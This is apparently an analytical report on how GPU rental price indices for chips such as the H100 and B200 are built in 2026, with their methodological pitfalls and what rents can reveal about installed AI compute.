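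Matching also has a weakness when new products are better value than old ones. In June 2026, Silicon Data's neocloud price was about $5.30 for the B200 and about $2.60 for the H100. The B200 has 2.3 times the H100's peak 8-bit speed, so the peak arithmetic that cost about $2.60 on an H100 cost about $2.30 on a B200, or 11% less. A matched-model index misses this saving for customers who switched chips, because it compares each chip's price only with its own earlier price.

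### Hedonic regression

A hedonic regression keeps all the offers and estimates what each feature is worth. The usual form is

ln p(i,t) = a(t) + b·x(i) + error

Here p(i,t) is the price of offer i in month t, and ln is the natural logarithm, which turns proportional differences into plain ones. The term x(i) lists the offer's features, such as its network speed, location and type of seller, and b holds the estimated value of each feature. The number a(t) is the part of the price level that all offers share in month t once the regression has allowed for their features. The index maker reads the price change from a(t):

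index in month t = 100 × exp(a(t) − a(0))

The example needs only one feature, with x equal to 1 for a hyperscaler and 0 for a marketplace. The regression estimates b as ln(7.00 ÷ 2.50), or 1.03, and a(t) as ln 2.50, or 0.92, in both months. The index stays at 100. If the analyst leaves out the type of seller, a(t) is the average logarithm of the price. It drops from 1.43 to 1.23, and the index falls by 19% again. The method therefore removes composition effects only for recorded features.

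Many relevant features are hard to record. A price page may list network speed but seldom lists how often machines fail or how quickly support staff answer. One remedy is to give each seller its own constant in the regression, which accounts for anything about the seller that stays the same over time. The regression then mostly compares each seller with itself, as a matched-model index does, but it still misses improvements that sellers don't announce.

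If the regression treats a new chip such as the B200 as its own feature, the estimated value of that feature absorbs the chip's whole price difference in its first month, and the index shows no saving. If the regression uses a measure of performance instead, the result depends on the measure. The B200 was 11% cheaper in June 2026 by 8-bit speed, but a switch to the newest chips would look like a far larger price cut by Li's measure for long agent tasks.

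*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much depends on such choices. It studies the price of AI services, which companies sell by the token, a small unit of text. From January 2025 to July 2026, matched-model indices fell by about 7% a year, while Zhu's main hedonic index, which uses benchmark scores to measure quality, fell by about 40% a year. Nearly all the difference came from a few months in which new and better models went on sale at prices close to those of the old ones. Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the benchmark scores gave falls of between 29% and 59% a year, and some of the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no fall. Zhu also had to re-estimate the value of quality over successive 13-month periods, because that value roughly halved during the study.

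Chip specifications are easier to measure than an AI model's ability, so this problem should be smaller for a hedonic index of GPU rents. Zhu cites Sawyer and O'Bryan, government statisticians who estimated hedonic models for the US producer price index for cloud services in 2023 and described the work as exploratory. Silicon Data's adjustments for network, cluster size and location have the same aim, whether or not its formula is hedonic.

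### Publishing each tier separately

An index maker can instead publish separate prices for unlike offers. Silicon Data publishes one H100 figure for neoclouds and marketplaces and another for hyperscalers. Pulse also publishes separate neocloud and hyperscaler series, using the same rules for both, and CCIR has its three tiers. In the worked example, the index maker would publish $7.00 and $2.50 in both months, and readers would see that neither price had changed.

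Tiers don't require estimating what a feature is worth, and they allow prices in different tiers to change at different rates, as neocloud and AWS prices for the H100 did in 2026. A hedonic regression with a single a(t) estimates one price change for the whole sample. If half the prices rose by 50% and the other half did not change, it would estimate a 22% rise, which no customer would have experienced.

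Splitting the index into tiers leaves fewer sellers in each, so one of them can move the median. CCIR requires only three sources and five observations for a rate, and its rates can shift when a seller changes tier, as the last section described. Composition effects also remain within each tier. A user who needs one number has to weight the tiers, and the weights should stay fixed between revisions. Equal weights would give $4.75 in both months of the example. Ideally the weights would reflect the hours that customers rent in each tier, but nobody publishes those figures.

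For the H100 in 2026, separate tiers seem safer than hedonic methods, because the market's main division is known and prices on its two sides moved differently. Hedonic methods are more useful for tracking the price of computing across chip generations, where tiers do not help.

### A change of source that looked like a price cut

Corrections can also fail when the data source changes, as in Zhu's AI services index. Zhu took prices up to July 2026 from archived copies of pricing pages and August's prices from live pages. Of the 295 listings in July and 242 in August, only 9 appeared in both months.

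Most of this turnover came from a change in how the data was collected, not from sellers. Each listing's identifier included its source, so a model collected from a live page counted as a new listing even if the archive had already recorded it. Of the 357 model names among the listings counted as new in August, 210 were already in July's data. The live pages also included models that the archive had never captured.

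With August included, the hedonic index's average fall from January 2025 was 52% a year instead of 40%, which implies a fall of about a third in that month alone. But 203 models had a price in both July and August, including those whose identifier changed, and 72% of them cost exactly the same.

The index fell even though it adjusts for quality, because the regression could not account for a change in which listings the collector could reach. The matched-model index did better, but it had only nine listings left to compare, and its annual decline also grew slightly, from 7% to about 10%. Matching by model across both sources would have given 203 comparisons and a more reliable estimate.

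Zhu had set a rule in advance for such cases, based on how much of the fall came from models newly added to the data. That share was only 12%, so the rule would have kept August. Zhu overrode the rule after seeing the data, arguing that no such attribution works when almost every listing changes at once, and reports the results both ways. A GPU index maker faces the same risk when switching from a seller's own website to a reseller that lists the same machines under other names.

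### Averaging and weighting

A single wrong price affects a median less than a mean, but a median can jump when prices form two clusters. If ten sellers offer an H100 at $2.50 and an eleventh mistypes its price as $250, the mean is $25 and the median is still $2.50. With 51 offers at $2.50 and 49 hyperscaler offers at $7.00, the median is $2.50. If 51 of the 100 offers come from hyperscalers the next day, the median rises to $7.00, while the mean rises by 2%. Medians therefore work best within a single tier, which is how CCIR and Pulse use them. Sarı takes the median of each provider's prices and then the median across all providers, including hyperscalers, so that index can jump in this way.

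An index's weights determine how much each seller's prices affect it. CCIR gives each company equal weight, however many offers it lists. This matters most for Vast.ai, where CCIR's *Vast.ai Observatory* (2026) counted 1,762 offers across 12 kinds of chip in early May. CF Benchmarks gives every offer equal weight but caps each seller at 25% of the total.

The cap can change the average substantially. Suppose Vast.ai supplies 60 of 100 offers at $1.93 and other sellers supply 40 at $3.00. Without the cap, the average is $2.36. With the cap, Vast.ai's weight falls to 25% and the average rises to $2.73.

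CF Benchmarks applies the cap only once and divides the surplus weight among the remaining sellers in proportion to their number of offers, which can push another seller well over the limit. If RunPod had 20 of the other 40 offers, its weight would rise from 20% to 37.5%.

SemiAnalysis gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces in its composite, but does not publish the weights. The composite has stayed near $2.80 since late 2025. It would be much higher if hyperscalers' posted on-demand prices, at $7 or more, made up a large share. SemiAnalysis presumably uses cheaper hyperscaler rates, such as spot prices, which would fit its preference for prices that change.

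Very few index makers try to weight prices by how many chips each seller has. GPU Markets does so in a research series published alongside its ordinary median. Sellers with more than 10,000 GPUs get a weight of 3, those with 1,000 to 10,000 a weight of 2, and smaller ones a weight of 1. The steps are deliberately coarse, so a dispute over whether a company has 8,000 or 12,000 chips changes its weight by one step at most. They also greatly understate differences in size, since a seller with 20,000 chips counts only three times as much as one with 500.

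### Missing prices and the timing of publication

CF Benchmarks and SemiAnalysis calculate their listing-based indices every hour. GPU Markets publishes every day, including weekends, and Silicon Data publishes every US business day. SemiAnalysis updates its survey monthly. Calculating an index more often adds little where sellers rarely change their prices, because most hourly readings repeat the previous one.

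More frequent collection also means more occasions on which a source fails to respond. Index makers handle this in three ways:

- SemiAnalysis carries a missing seller's last price forward for a limited time.
- CF Benchmarks carries each price forward for up to 24 hours and then drops it. If fewer than five sellers remain, it publishes the previous index value again.
- GPU Markets publishes no figure on a day when fewer than three sellers supply usable prices, and gives the reason in its place.

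The second approach can make a broken feed look like stable prices. If Shadeform stopped responding for more than a day, CF Benchmarks would lose 13 of its 15 sellers, and the index would stay at its last value until the feed returned. The firm says it would notify its paying users, but anyone who later looked at a chart of the index would see only a flat line.

Wong (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations*, measured how much missing prices distort a GPU price index. Wong used asking prices on Vast.ai for the H100, the A100 and three gaming chips. For each chip, Wong sorted offers into at most six groups by machine size and whether the machine was in a data centre, then took the median of the group prices as the index. Wong then deleted prices over a 190-day test period and compared the resulting index with the complete one.

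When whole weeks of data were missing, Wong could publish the index on only 77% of days, but it was exactly right on those days. When only the cheaper groups were missing, Wong could publish on 86% of days, but the index was wrong by about 8% on average. This error is another composition effect, and it is harder to notice than a gap because a plausible number still appears. It is nearly as large as the 10% rise that Silicon Data recorded for the H100 between December 2025 and January 2026.

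Repeating the last published index value hardly reduced the error, because that value was often already wrong. Carrying forward each group's own last price for up to seven days, and then taking the median again, cut the error to under 1%. SemiAnalysis' practice of filling in each seller's price separately is similar. The result comes from one marketplace and from gaps that Wong created in the data. The better method also uses more detailed data than the others, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other indices.

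Wong also tested smoothing. With a fifth of the prices missing at random, a median of the past seven days' index values was slightly closer to the true level than the unsmoothed index, but it moved in the wrong direction on 60% of days, compared with 35% for the unsmoothed index. CF Benchmarks uses no smoothing, because traders need to be able to reproduce each index value from that hour's prices. SemiAnalysis blends each new survey result gradually into its composite, which avoids sudden jumps but means the composite takes longer to reflect price changes.

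### The same months in different indices

The table sets out what the main series recorded for the H100 between late 2025 and October 2026.

| Series | Period | H100 price |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, composite | October 2025 to March 2026 | $2.84 to $2.80 |
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 |
| Sarı, posted on-demand prices | Year to May 2026 | Within a "tight band", along with the H200 and A100 |
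| Silicon Data, neoclouds | March 2026 | Almost unchanged |
| Silicon Data, neoclouds | May 2026 | Modest rise, to $2.64 |
| Ornn | April to May 2026 | Up 63% within a month to about $3.20, then down to $2.63 |
| Silicon Data, neoclouds | January to early August 2026 | Just under $2 to close to $3 |
| Ornn | January to October 2026 | Up 35% |

The two SemiAnalysis series differ mainly because they cover different kinds of rental. In October 2025 a one-year contract cost 40% less than the composite price, but by March the discount was only 16%. The shortage raised the price of long contracts and did not move the composite. SemiAnalysis' record of on-demand prices helps explain this. On-demand prices were between about $2.20 and $3.00 from October to January, and from February the entry is "sold out", so customers who wanted a chip immediately found none available before they saw a higher price.

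It is still odd that the composite did not rise, since it includes survey answers. If the answers had a weight of 20% and rose by $0.65, as the one-year price did, the other inputs would have had to fall by about $0.21 for the composite to fall by $0.04. More likely, the survey's weight is small, or the gradual blending had not yet brought in the latest answers.

Silicon Data's figures only partly fit SemiAnalysis' view that posted prices follow contract prices. Between December and January, Silicon Data's H100 price rose by 10%, while SemiAnalysis' one-year contract price rose by only about 3%. In March, Silicon Data's price barely moved, while the one-year price rose by 13%. Marketplace owners can change their prices any day, so the marketplaces in Silicon Data's sample may have reacted to the shortage first. A few months of data aren't enough to show which kind of price leads.

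Silicon Data and Ornn disagree most about the B200. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, reported that Ornn's B200 price rose 114% in about six weeks, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95. According to the unofficial guide, Silicon Data's price rose 24% in March. The periods overlap only partly, so some of the gap may come from April. But Ornn's starting price looks too low to represent the whole market. It was slightly below the $2.35 that SemiAnalysis gives for a one-year H100 contract that month, although the B200 has more than twice the H100's peak speed. By late April, Ornn's price was close to others, such as CCIR's early May price of $4.82 for its cheapest tier. A few unusually cheap early deals, or a change in the mix of deals, would exaggerate the rise. Either can easily happen in a transaction index, which has no price for the many machines that nobody rented that week.

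A few unusual deals could also explain Ornn's H100 spike in May, which did not appear in Silicon Data's wider sample. Silicon Data's head of research has argued that different data and methods give different results. This is a fair point, although he had an interest in his firm's steadier series.

Ornn and Silicon Data both show rental prices rising over the longer run. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports Ornn data showing that from January to October 2026 the H100 rose by 35%, the B200 by 120% and the H200 by 160%. The press got these figures through the venture firm a16z, whose crypto arm has invested in Ornn, but Silicon Data's H100 index had also risen by roughly half by August. The two firms still differ on the size of the increase, and the different end dates explain some of the gap.

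In the May edition of Sarı's index, the newest chips had roughly doubled in price, while prices for the H100, H200 and A100 had hardly changed. By November, Sarı reported a median H100 price of $3.92, up from about $3 earlier, but the number of providers had also grown from 52 to 75. The two medians alone therefore can't show how much of the increase came from sellers who raised their prices. Sarı warns that the providers and chip versions change from month to month. A matched-model calculation on the same data would separate price increases by existing sellers from changes in the sample.

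An index's level, like its trend, depends on the source of its prices. In mid-October 2026, an index of neocloud transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The transaction price was 22% below the median advertised price, about the same gap that Compute Desk found for B300s in April. An analyst who switched from transaction prices to advertised prices at that point would record a 29% jump in H100 rents even if no price had changed.

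## What a rental price can say about the quantity of compute

Suppose an index maker solved all of these problems and published the exact average rent of an H100 every day. An analyst could use the index to track how fast demand for compute was growing relative to the number of chips. But the same rise in price can come with a small or a very large increase in the number of chips, so the analyst would need other data to work out how many chips there were.

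### Why rents follow demand in the short run

Operators cannot add AI chips quickly, because they have to order servers, wait for them and find a building with enough power. In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis heard that lead times for new Blackwell systems ran into June and July, and found that customers had already booked all the capacity due before August or September. Factories also had little spare capacity. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, forecast that orders for N3, one of the most advanced processes at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, would exceed its capacity in the second half of the year. Memory factories were already running at more than 90% of capacity.

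The supply of H100s is even less flexible. Runpod's *The GPU supply supercycle is here* (2026) says that Nvidia has stopped making Hopper chips and that buyers can no longer get new ones in meaningful volume. Runpod rents out GPUs and benefits when customers commit early. A few dealers also still advertise new H100 servers, presumably from leftover stock. Still, higher rents can't add many more H100s to the total supply.

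Over a few months, rents change mainly because demand changes. Tunguz found that every major model release since September 2025 coincided with a jump in the B200's price or came just before one. Releases are so frequent that some jumps would follow one by chance, but the timing is consistent with demand suddenly outgrowing supply. At the 2.6-fold annual growth given on Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page, the world's stock of compute grew by about 12% during the six weeks in which Ornn's B200 price rose 114%, so the rising price was not a sign of shrinking capacity.

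### The formula

The simplest model of this market has one equation for the hours that customers want:

hours wanted = D × P^(−e)

P is the price of an hour. D is the level of demand, meaning the hours customers would want if the price were $1. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly customers react to price. If e is 0.5, a price rise of 1% cuts the hours they want by about 0.5%. Now let Q be capacity, the hours that the installed chips can supply, and suppose the price adjusts until customers want exactly that many. Then Q = D × P^(−e), and taking logarithms gives

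ln D = ln Q + e·ln P

If capacity has grown by a factor of g and the price has changed by a factor of p, demand has grown by a factor of g × p^e.

For example, capacity grew 2.6-fold, and Ornn recorded a 35% rise in the H100's rent between January and October 2026. The two periods differ slightly, so the results are approximate. If e is 1, demand grew about 3.5-fold (2.6 × 1.35). If e is 0.5, it grew about 3.0-fold (2.6 × √1.35).

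The result also depends on which chip's price represents the market. Q is the quantity of all chips in H100-equivalents, so P should be the price of an H100-equivalent hour across all of them, and no index measures that. Ornn's B200 price rose by 120% over the same months. The table shows, for each chip, how much demand grew if capacity grew 2.6-fold and that chip's price is representative.

| Elasticity (e) | Growth in demand, H100 price (+35%) | Growth in demand, B200 price (+120%) |
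|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8× | 3.0× |
| 0.5 | 3.0× | 3.9× |
| 1 | 3.5× | 5.7× |
| 2 | 4.7× | 12.6× |

All these figures depend on knowing how much capacity grew. Without that, the equation has one known quantity and three unknowns. Even if e is set at 0.5, a 35% rise in price means only that demand grew by a factor 1.16 times that of capacity. Capacity may have stood still while demand grew 16%, doubled while demand grew 2.3 times, or grown fivefold while demand grew 5.8 times. H100 rents have recently moved in opposite directions during similar growth in capacity. They fell in 2025, when the world's stock of compute roughly tripled, and rose over the following year, when it grew 2.6-fold.

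To recover the growth of Q from a price, an analyst needs:

- the growth of demand, measured without using the price
- the elasticity, for a period of the same length
- the share of available hours that customers used at the start and the end, because the equation assumes that it hasn't changed
- a price for the whole market rather than one chip

Even then the equation gives only growth, so the analyst also needs a count of the chips at some starting date.

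Demand is the hardest of these to measure. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) collects the available proxies. The number of tokens that Google processes has grown about tenfold in a year, and so has an outside estimate for all providers. If demand for compute had also grown tenfold while rents rose 35%, the equation would imply that capacity had grown by a factor of 7.4 with e at 1, or 8.6 with e at 0.5. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a given model grows by a factor of 3.4 a year.

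The tenfold figure is a poor measure of D, and Epoch AI itself gives most of the reasons. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind these tokens are, and better software has been cutting the computing each token needs. A tenfold rise in tokens may therefore need only three or four times as many GPU-hours. Any error in the demand figure carries over in full to the estimate of Q, so overstating demand growth by a factor of two overstates capacity growth by the same factor.

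### How strongly customers react to price

There seems to be no reliable estimate of the elasticity of demand for GPU-hours. The published figures are for AI services, and some of them are assumptions.

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) sets the elasticity of demand for AI computing between 0.2 and 0.7 in a model of energy use, on the grounds that electricity and compute are a small part of what AI services are worth. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), which studies cryptocurrencies whose miners would run AI models instead of solving useless puzzles, puts the elasticity above 1 because a lower price makes many new uses worthwhile. At an elasticity of 1, customers' total spending stays the same when the price changes. A price rise would therefore increase the industry's revenue under the first paper's values and reduce it under the second's.

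The best statistical evidence comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a working paper that uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many AI models. Several companies often sell access to the same open-source model at different prices. Comparing sellers of the same model on the same day, the team found that a seller whose price rose by 1% handled about 1.1% fewer tokens. That figure includes customers who moved to a cheaper seller, and OpenRouter's software partly chooses sellers by price, so total AI use must respond less to price. The team concludes that lower prices do not raise total spending in the short run. They leave open a larger response over several years, since companies take time to decide how much to use AI.

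Fortune (2026) reported that falling token prices had not set off a surge in American businesses' demand for the best models, based on data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending.

Demand for GPU-hours should react less to rents than demand for tokens reacts to token prices, because hardware is only part of a token's price. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models rose from 38% to more than 70% in a few months, so compute now costs it at most 30 cents per dollar of revenue. If rents rose by 10% and Anthropic passed on the full increase, its prices would rise by at most 3%. With a 3% rise and a token elasticity of 1.1, customers would use 3.3% fewer tokens, which makes the elasticity for GPU-hours about 0.33. The true figure would be somewhat higher, since a company can also respond to higher rents by switching to smaller models or writing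 more efficient software.

Other customers have less room to absorb a price increase. A start-up that has raised a fixed sum to train a model must buy 9% fewer hours if the price rises 10%, so its elasticity is about 1. SemiAnalysis argues that demand is "relatively inelastic (for now)" because users of AI tools earn back five to ten times what they spend. That may be true of the keenest users, but customers cut their least valuable spending first when prices rise, and the return on that spending may be well below the average. SemiAnalysis' own spending on tokens has reached about 30% of what it pays its staff, according to Nishball and colleagues, and few firms could ignore a price increase on an expense that large.

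When the elasticity e is low, rents are very sensitive to gaps between demand and capacity. With e at 0.2, rents rise by 35% when demand outgrows capacity by only 6%. With e at 1, the same rise requires demand to outgrow capacity by 35%. A mild shortage among customers who can't wait therefore raises rents as much as a severe shortage among customers who can.

### The price of the marginal hour

The equation treats all chips as if they were for rent at one price, but most are not. Some are used by their owners, and others are under contracts at prices set years ago. An index records the price of the marginal hour, meaning one that a customer can still rent.

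The size of this open part matters because demand that the rest can't absorb moves to it. Suppose there are 100 chips, and 90 of them are held by their owners or by customers on long contracts. Demand then rises by 5%, and the holders of the 90 chips look for 5 more on the open market. Customers there now want 15 chips at the old price, but only 10 are available. With e at 0.5, the price has to rise by 125% to bring demand back down to 10. If all 100 chips had been on the open market, the same increase in demand would have raised the price by 10%.

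In early 2026, SemiAnalysis saw AI developers supplement their long-term clusters with shorter contracts. The developers also renewed the contracts on their old H100 and H200 clusters, so those chips did not come back to the market.

Nobody has published a direct estimate of the share of the world's compute that is openly for rent, but Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 imply an upper limit. Meta owned about 10% of the world total. Google owned about a quarter and used roughly half of that outside its cloud division. Epoch AI estimates that, of about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, xAI used about 0.6 million and OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million. OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so it keeps them for years.

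| Use of the world's AI compute, end of 2025 | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Meta's own chips | 10% |
| Google's chips outside its cloud division | 12% |
| xAI's data centres | 4% |
| Rented by OpenAI and Anthropic | 18% |
| Everything else | 56% |

The shares are rough because they mix chips sold with chips in operation. The last row still includes what Microsoft and Amazon use themselves, the part of Google's cloud that runs Gemini for businesses, and chips that governments and Chinese companies keep for their own use. Even if all of it were rented out, the rental market, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would be at most 74% of the world's compute. Since most rental volume is in contracts of six months or longer, less than 37% of the world's compute could be rented on shorter terms. The true share is probably far lower. The consulting firm BCG reports that data-centre vacancy is 1% and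 that customers have committed to roughly 92% of new capacity before it is built. Those figures refer to data-centre space rather than chips, but they suggest that little capacity is left over.

Owners can't easily move chips between their own work and the rental market, so the market rent may not measure the value of the chips they use themselves. Meta would have to build a rental business to rent out its chips, and Google's customers would need software that runs on TPUs. If chips moved easily, the market rent would measure the value of compute everywhere. A Google TPU that could rent for $2 an hour, for example, would be used to recommend videos only when the result was worth more than $2 an hour. Chips do move eventually, as when xAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, but through large private contracts that most indices never record.

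Chips also go unused inside contracts. SemiAnalysis found that customers who held on-demand machines during the shortage refused to give them up, even though prices had risen. BCG cites a finding by the software company Cast.AI that some business customers use as little as 5% of the capacity of their GPU clusters, though the leading AI developers probably use far more. Hoarding raises D without increasing the amount of computing done. Because of the unused capacity, the same chips could also do much more work without changing Q.

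### From rents to the price of a chip

Over several years, owners can add chips, and they will do so only if rents cover the cost. That ties the rent to the purchase price:

rent per hour = chip price × (interest rate + depreciation rate) ÷ hours rented per year + running costs per hour

Interest is what the owner pays lenders or could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. Depreciation is the share of its value that a chip loses each year as it ages and better chips arrive.

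Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives a median asking price of $324,438 for a new server with eight H100s, or $40,555 per chip. Hashrate Index belongs to Luxor, a company that trades computing hardware. If interest is 10% a year and depreciation is 25%, the owner needs $14,194 a year from each chip. At 70% utilisation, the chip is rented for 6,132 hours a year, so the rent has to be about $2.31 an hour before running costs.

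*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a study of how AI companies bill for computing, offers a check. It starts from a cheaper server, at $285,000, and adds 18% for networking and storage. It spreads the cost over five years at 9.33% interest, which comes to about 26% of the cost each year instead of 35%, and then adds maintenance and hosting. The total per hour of use is $2.40 at 70% utilisation, $1.90 at 90% and $3.40 at 50%, so the share of hours rented matters as much as the price of the server.

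Some calculations omit interest. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) divides the purchase price by the hours a chip will run over its life and adds power and maintenance. For the $40,555 chip, over five years at 70% utilisation, that gives $1.32 an hour before power and maintenance. Including 9.33% interest over the same five years raises the figure to about $1.72.

An analyst can also use the formula in reverse to estimate what an owner earns. *Who Pays for Thinking?* implies running costs of about $4,000 a year per chip. A customer on a one-year contract pays for every hour, so idle time doesn't reduce the owner's income. At the October 2025 contract price of $1.70, the owner of a $40,555 chip kept about $10,900 a year after running costs, or 27% of the purchase price. At the March 2026 price of $2.35, the owner kept about $16,600, or 41%. The rent rose by 38%, but the owner's income after running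 costs rose by 52% because those costs stayed the same. These figures assume that the price of a server stayed constant, but it changed.

This formula does not include the number of chips in the world. If factories could make any number of chips at a constant cost per chip, competition would push rents towards the full cost of owning one, and rents would stay there whether the world installed five million chips or fifty million. Rents would then carry no information about growth in compute. They carry some now because factories can't make chips fast enough to meet demand.

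### What rising rents on old chips imply

GPU rents rose in 2026, although a chip's rent should normally fall as newer chips arrive and it loses value. Asianet Newsable reports an a16z analysis that compared rents with a straight-line path on which a chip loses all its value over six years. Rents for every model in the analysis were between 9% and 143% above that path. Even the A100, which first shipped six years ago and should be worth nothing on that schedule, cost more to rent than in January.

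Prices for used hardware also suggest a depreciation rate well below the 25% a year in the example. Hashrate Index found refurbished H100 servers on offer at 76% of the price of new ones. That implies a loss of about 13% a year if the servers were two years old on average, or about 9% if they were three. Dealers' asking prices are weak evidence, though, and the price of a new H100 server has changed since 2023.

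Slower depreciation lowers the rent an owner needs. If the rate in the example were 15% instead of 25%, the required rent would fall from $2.31 to $1.65 before running costs. Investors who expect the lower rate will buy chips that others would reject, and lenders will offer better terms on loans secured by chips. According to SemiAnalysis, high rents also let existing chips earn money for longer, so their owners put off replacing them. An old H100 that its owner would otherwise have switched off keeps running and adds to installed compute.

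High rents today are weak evidence of slow depreciation because a chip's value depends on all its future rents. According to BCG, H100 rents fell from around $8 an hour in early 2024 to $1.96 in late 2025. A buyer who valued an H100 by its peak rent would have paid far too much.

The gap in performance between old and new chips suggests that the same could happen again. Nishball and colleagues report that the best GB300 system they tested served the DeepSeek R1 model about 17 times as fast per chip as the best H100 system, at a total cost per chip only about 70% higher, so a token costs roughly a tenth as much on the newer chip for that job. If customers could rent as many GB300s as they wanted at close to cost, nobody would pay more than $2 an hour to run such a model on an H100. The H100 remains better suited to some training jobs, as SemiAnalysis notes, and most inference setups are less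 tuned than the best one. But much of the H100's current rent must reflect the shortage of Blackwell chips. Its price is therefore a better gauge of market-wide scarcity than of the number of H100s, and it could fall sharply once enough newer chips arrive.

### Scarcity now, capacity later

The strongest argument for using rents as a measure starts with their direction, which can be interpreted without knowing the elasticity. If rents rise while customers are already using all the available chips, demand has grown faster than capacity, whether e is 0.2 or 2. Combined with Epoch AI's chip count, the rise in rents during 2026 implies that demand for compute grew more than 2.6-fold in a year. A chip count alone isn't enough to establish this, because new chips may sit idle.

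High rents can also be an early sign that capacity will grow. An owner who earns back 41% of a chip's price in a year has a strong incentive to buy more, and SemiAnalysis describes neoclouds hurrying to secure hardware before prices rise further. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) calculates that a rack of 72 of Nvidia's newest chips, rented out for a year at on-demand prices, brings in much more than the rack costs to buy and run. The calculation assumes list prices and full use, so most owners will earn less. Even so, few investments pay back that quickly, and money will keep flowing into chips as long as they appear to.

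The case is weaker for flat or falling rents. SemiAnalysis considers utilisation a better short-term gauge of on-demand demand than price, because on-demand prices rarely change. Its composite index stayed flat while on-demand chips sold out. Customers who find nothing to rent add to D, but their demand doesn't change a fixed list price.

A strong incentive to build does not always lead to more building, either. According to Nishball and colleagues, Nvidia and TSMC have not raised their prices to match what their customers now earn, so more companies want chips at the current price than can get them. Runpod says that the largest cloud companies have bought up factory output for the next three years or more. Higher rents then mostly change who gets the chips and how much the owners earn, and have little effect on how many chips the factories deliver.

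Rents can even rise because companies are building less capacity. In January 2026 memory prices soared, and server makers raised their own prices by far more than the extra cost of the memory. SemiAnalysis reports that some operators delayed or abandoned planned clusters because they were no longer profitable, which tightened the rental market further. An analyst who had only the index would have seen rents rise that winter and expected more chips, even though part of the increase came from a shortfall in new capacity.

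## Rental prices set against counts of installed compute

Researchers have estimated quarterly AI chip sales back to 2022. Over those years, H100 rents peaked in one shortage, fell for well over a year and rose again in another, so changes in rents can be compared with growth in the number of chips.

### From company accounts to chip counts

For Nvidia, Epoch AI turns the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing into a count for each chip model:

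chips sold = revenue from AI computing × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price per chip

The revenue figure is reliable. It rose from $11.3 billion in the financial year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. The shares come mostly from what Nvidia tells investors, and the prices from press reports and analysts. In the quarter to January 2025, for example, Nvidia's revenue from Blackwell chips was about $11 billion. At Epoch AI's price range of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, that implies sales of between 260,000 and 330,000 chips.

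For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 financial year, and 65–70% of that came from custom accelerators rather than networking parts. Meta reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom that year, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. To get a price per TPU, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the parts and allows for Broadcom's profit:

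price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make. At a 60% margin Google would pay $12,500, close to Epoch AI's central estimate of $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, at which the same money would buy 50% more chips than at Epoch AI's estimate.

Less data is available on Amazon's and Huawei's chips. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to spread that total over two years. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies entirely on analysts, whose estimates for the Ascend 910B in 2024 range from 200,000 to 450,000 chips.

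Epoch AI then converts each count to H100-equivalents using peak 8-bit speed. A Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s in this data, compared with 2.3 for a standalone B200, because most Blackwells go into 72-chip racks, where each chip is rated about 10% faster.

### How far off the counts can be

Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, which allows a rare check on Epoch AI's model. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. It undercounts Blackwells by about 1.2 million H100-equivalents and overcounts Hoppers by about 0.3 million, so the net error is around 5% of the world total at that time.

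The estimates for other makers have moved much more. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), a January revision raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%, but their estimated number by only 5% and cost by 3%, because Epoch AI had changed its view of how quickly Google moved to newer, faster models. In March, Epoch AI cut its Trainium2 count from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon's disclosure.

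Epoch AI based its old Trainium2 figure on data centres. It used satellite images and statements from Amazon to estimate that two sites built for Anthropic held about a million of the chips, then guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held. Reasonable guesses gave totals from 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon's true figure was near the bottom of that range.

Errors like these matter less for growth rates than for totals. If Epoch AI assumed prices 20% too high in every year, each year's count would be 17% too low, but the growth rate would be right. The estimated growth rate is wrong when the error differs between chip generations. Undercounting Blackwells, for instance, makes growth in 2025 look slower than it was.

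Measured or disclosed power use could provide another check on counts of installed compute. Epoch AI instead calculates power by multiplying each chip's rated power by the number of chips, and estimates that a whole data centre draws about twice as much as the chips inside it. The chips shipped from 2022 to September 2025 have a combined rating of about 11 gigawatts, so the data centres that house them would need about 22 gigawatts. This figure can't be used to check the chip count because it is calculated from that count.

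OpenAI has disclosed some figures for its data centre capacity. It used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI. At the ratings above, one gigawatt powers about 390,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are A100s, 710,000 if they are H100s and 900,000 if they are B300s. Even with no Blackwell chips such as the B300, OpenAI's 0.6 gigawatts could therefore have powered between about 240,000 and 430,000 H100-equivalents, depending on its mix of A100s and H100s.

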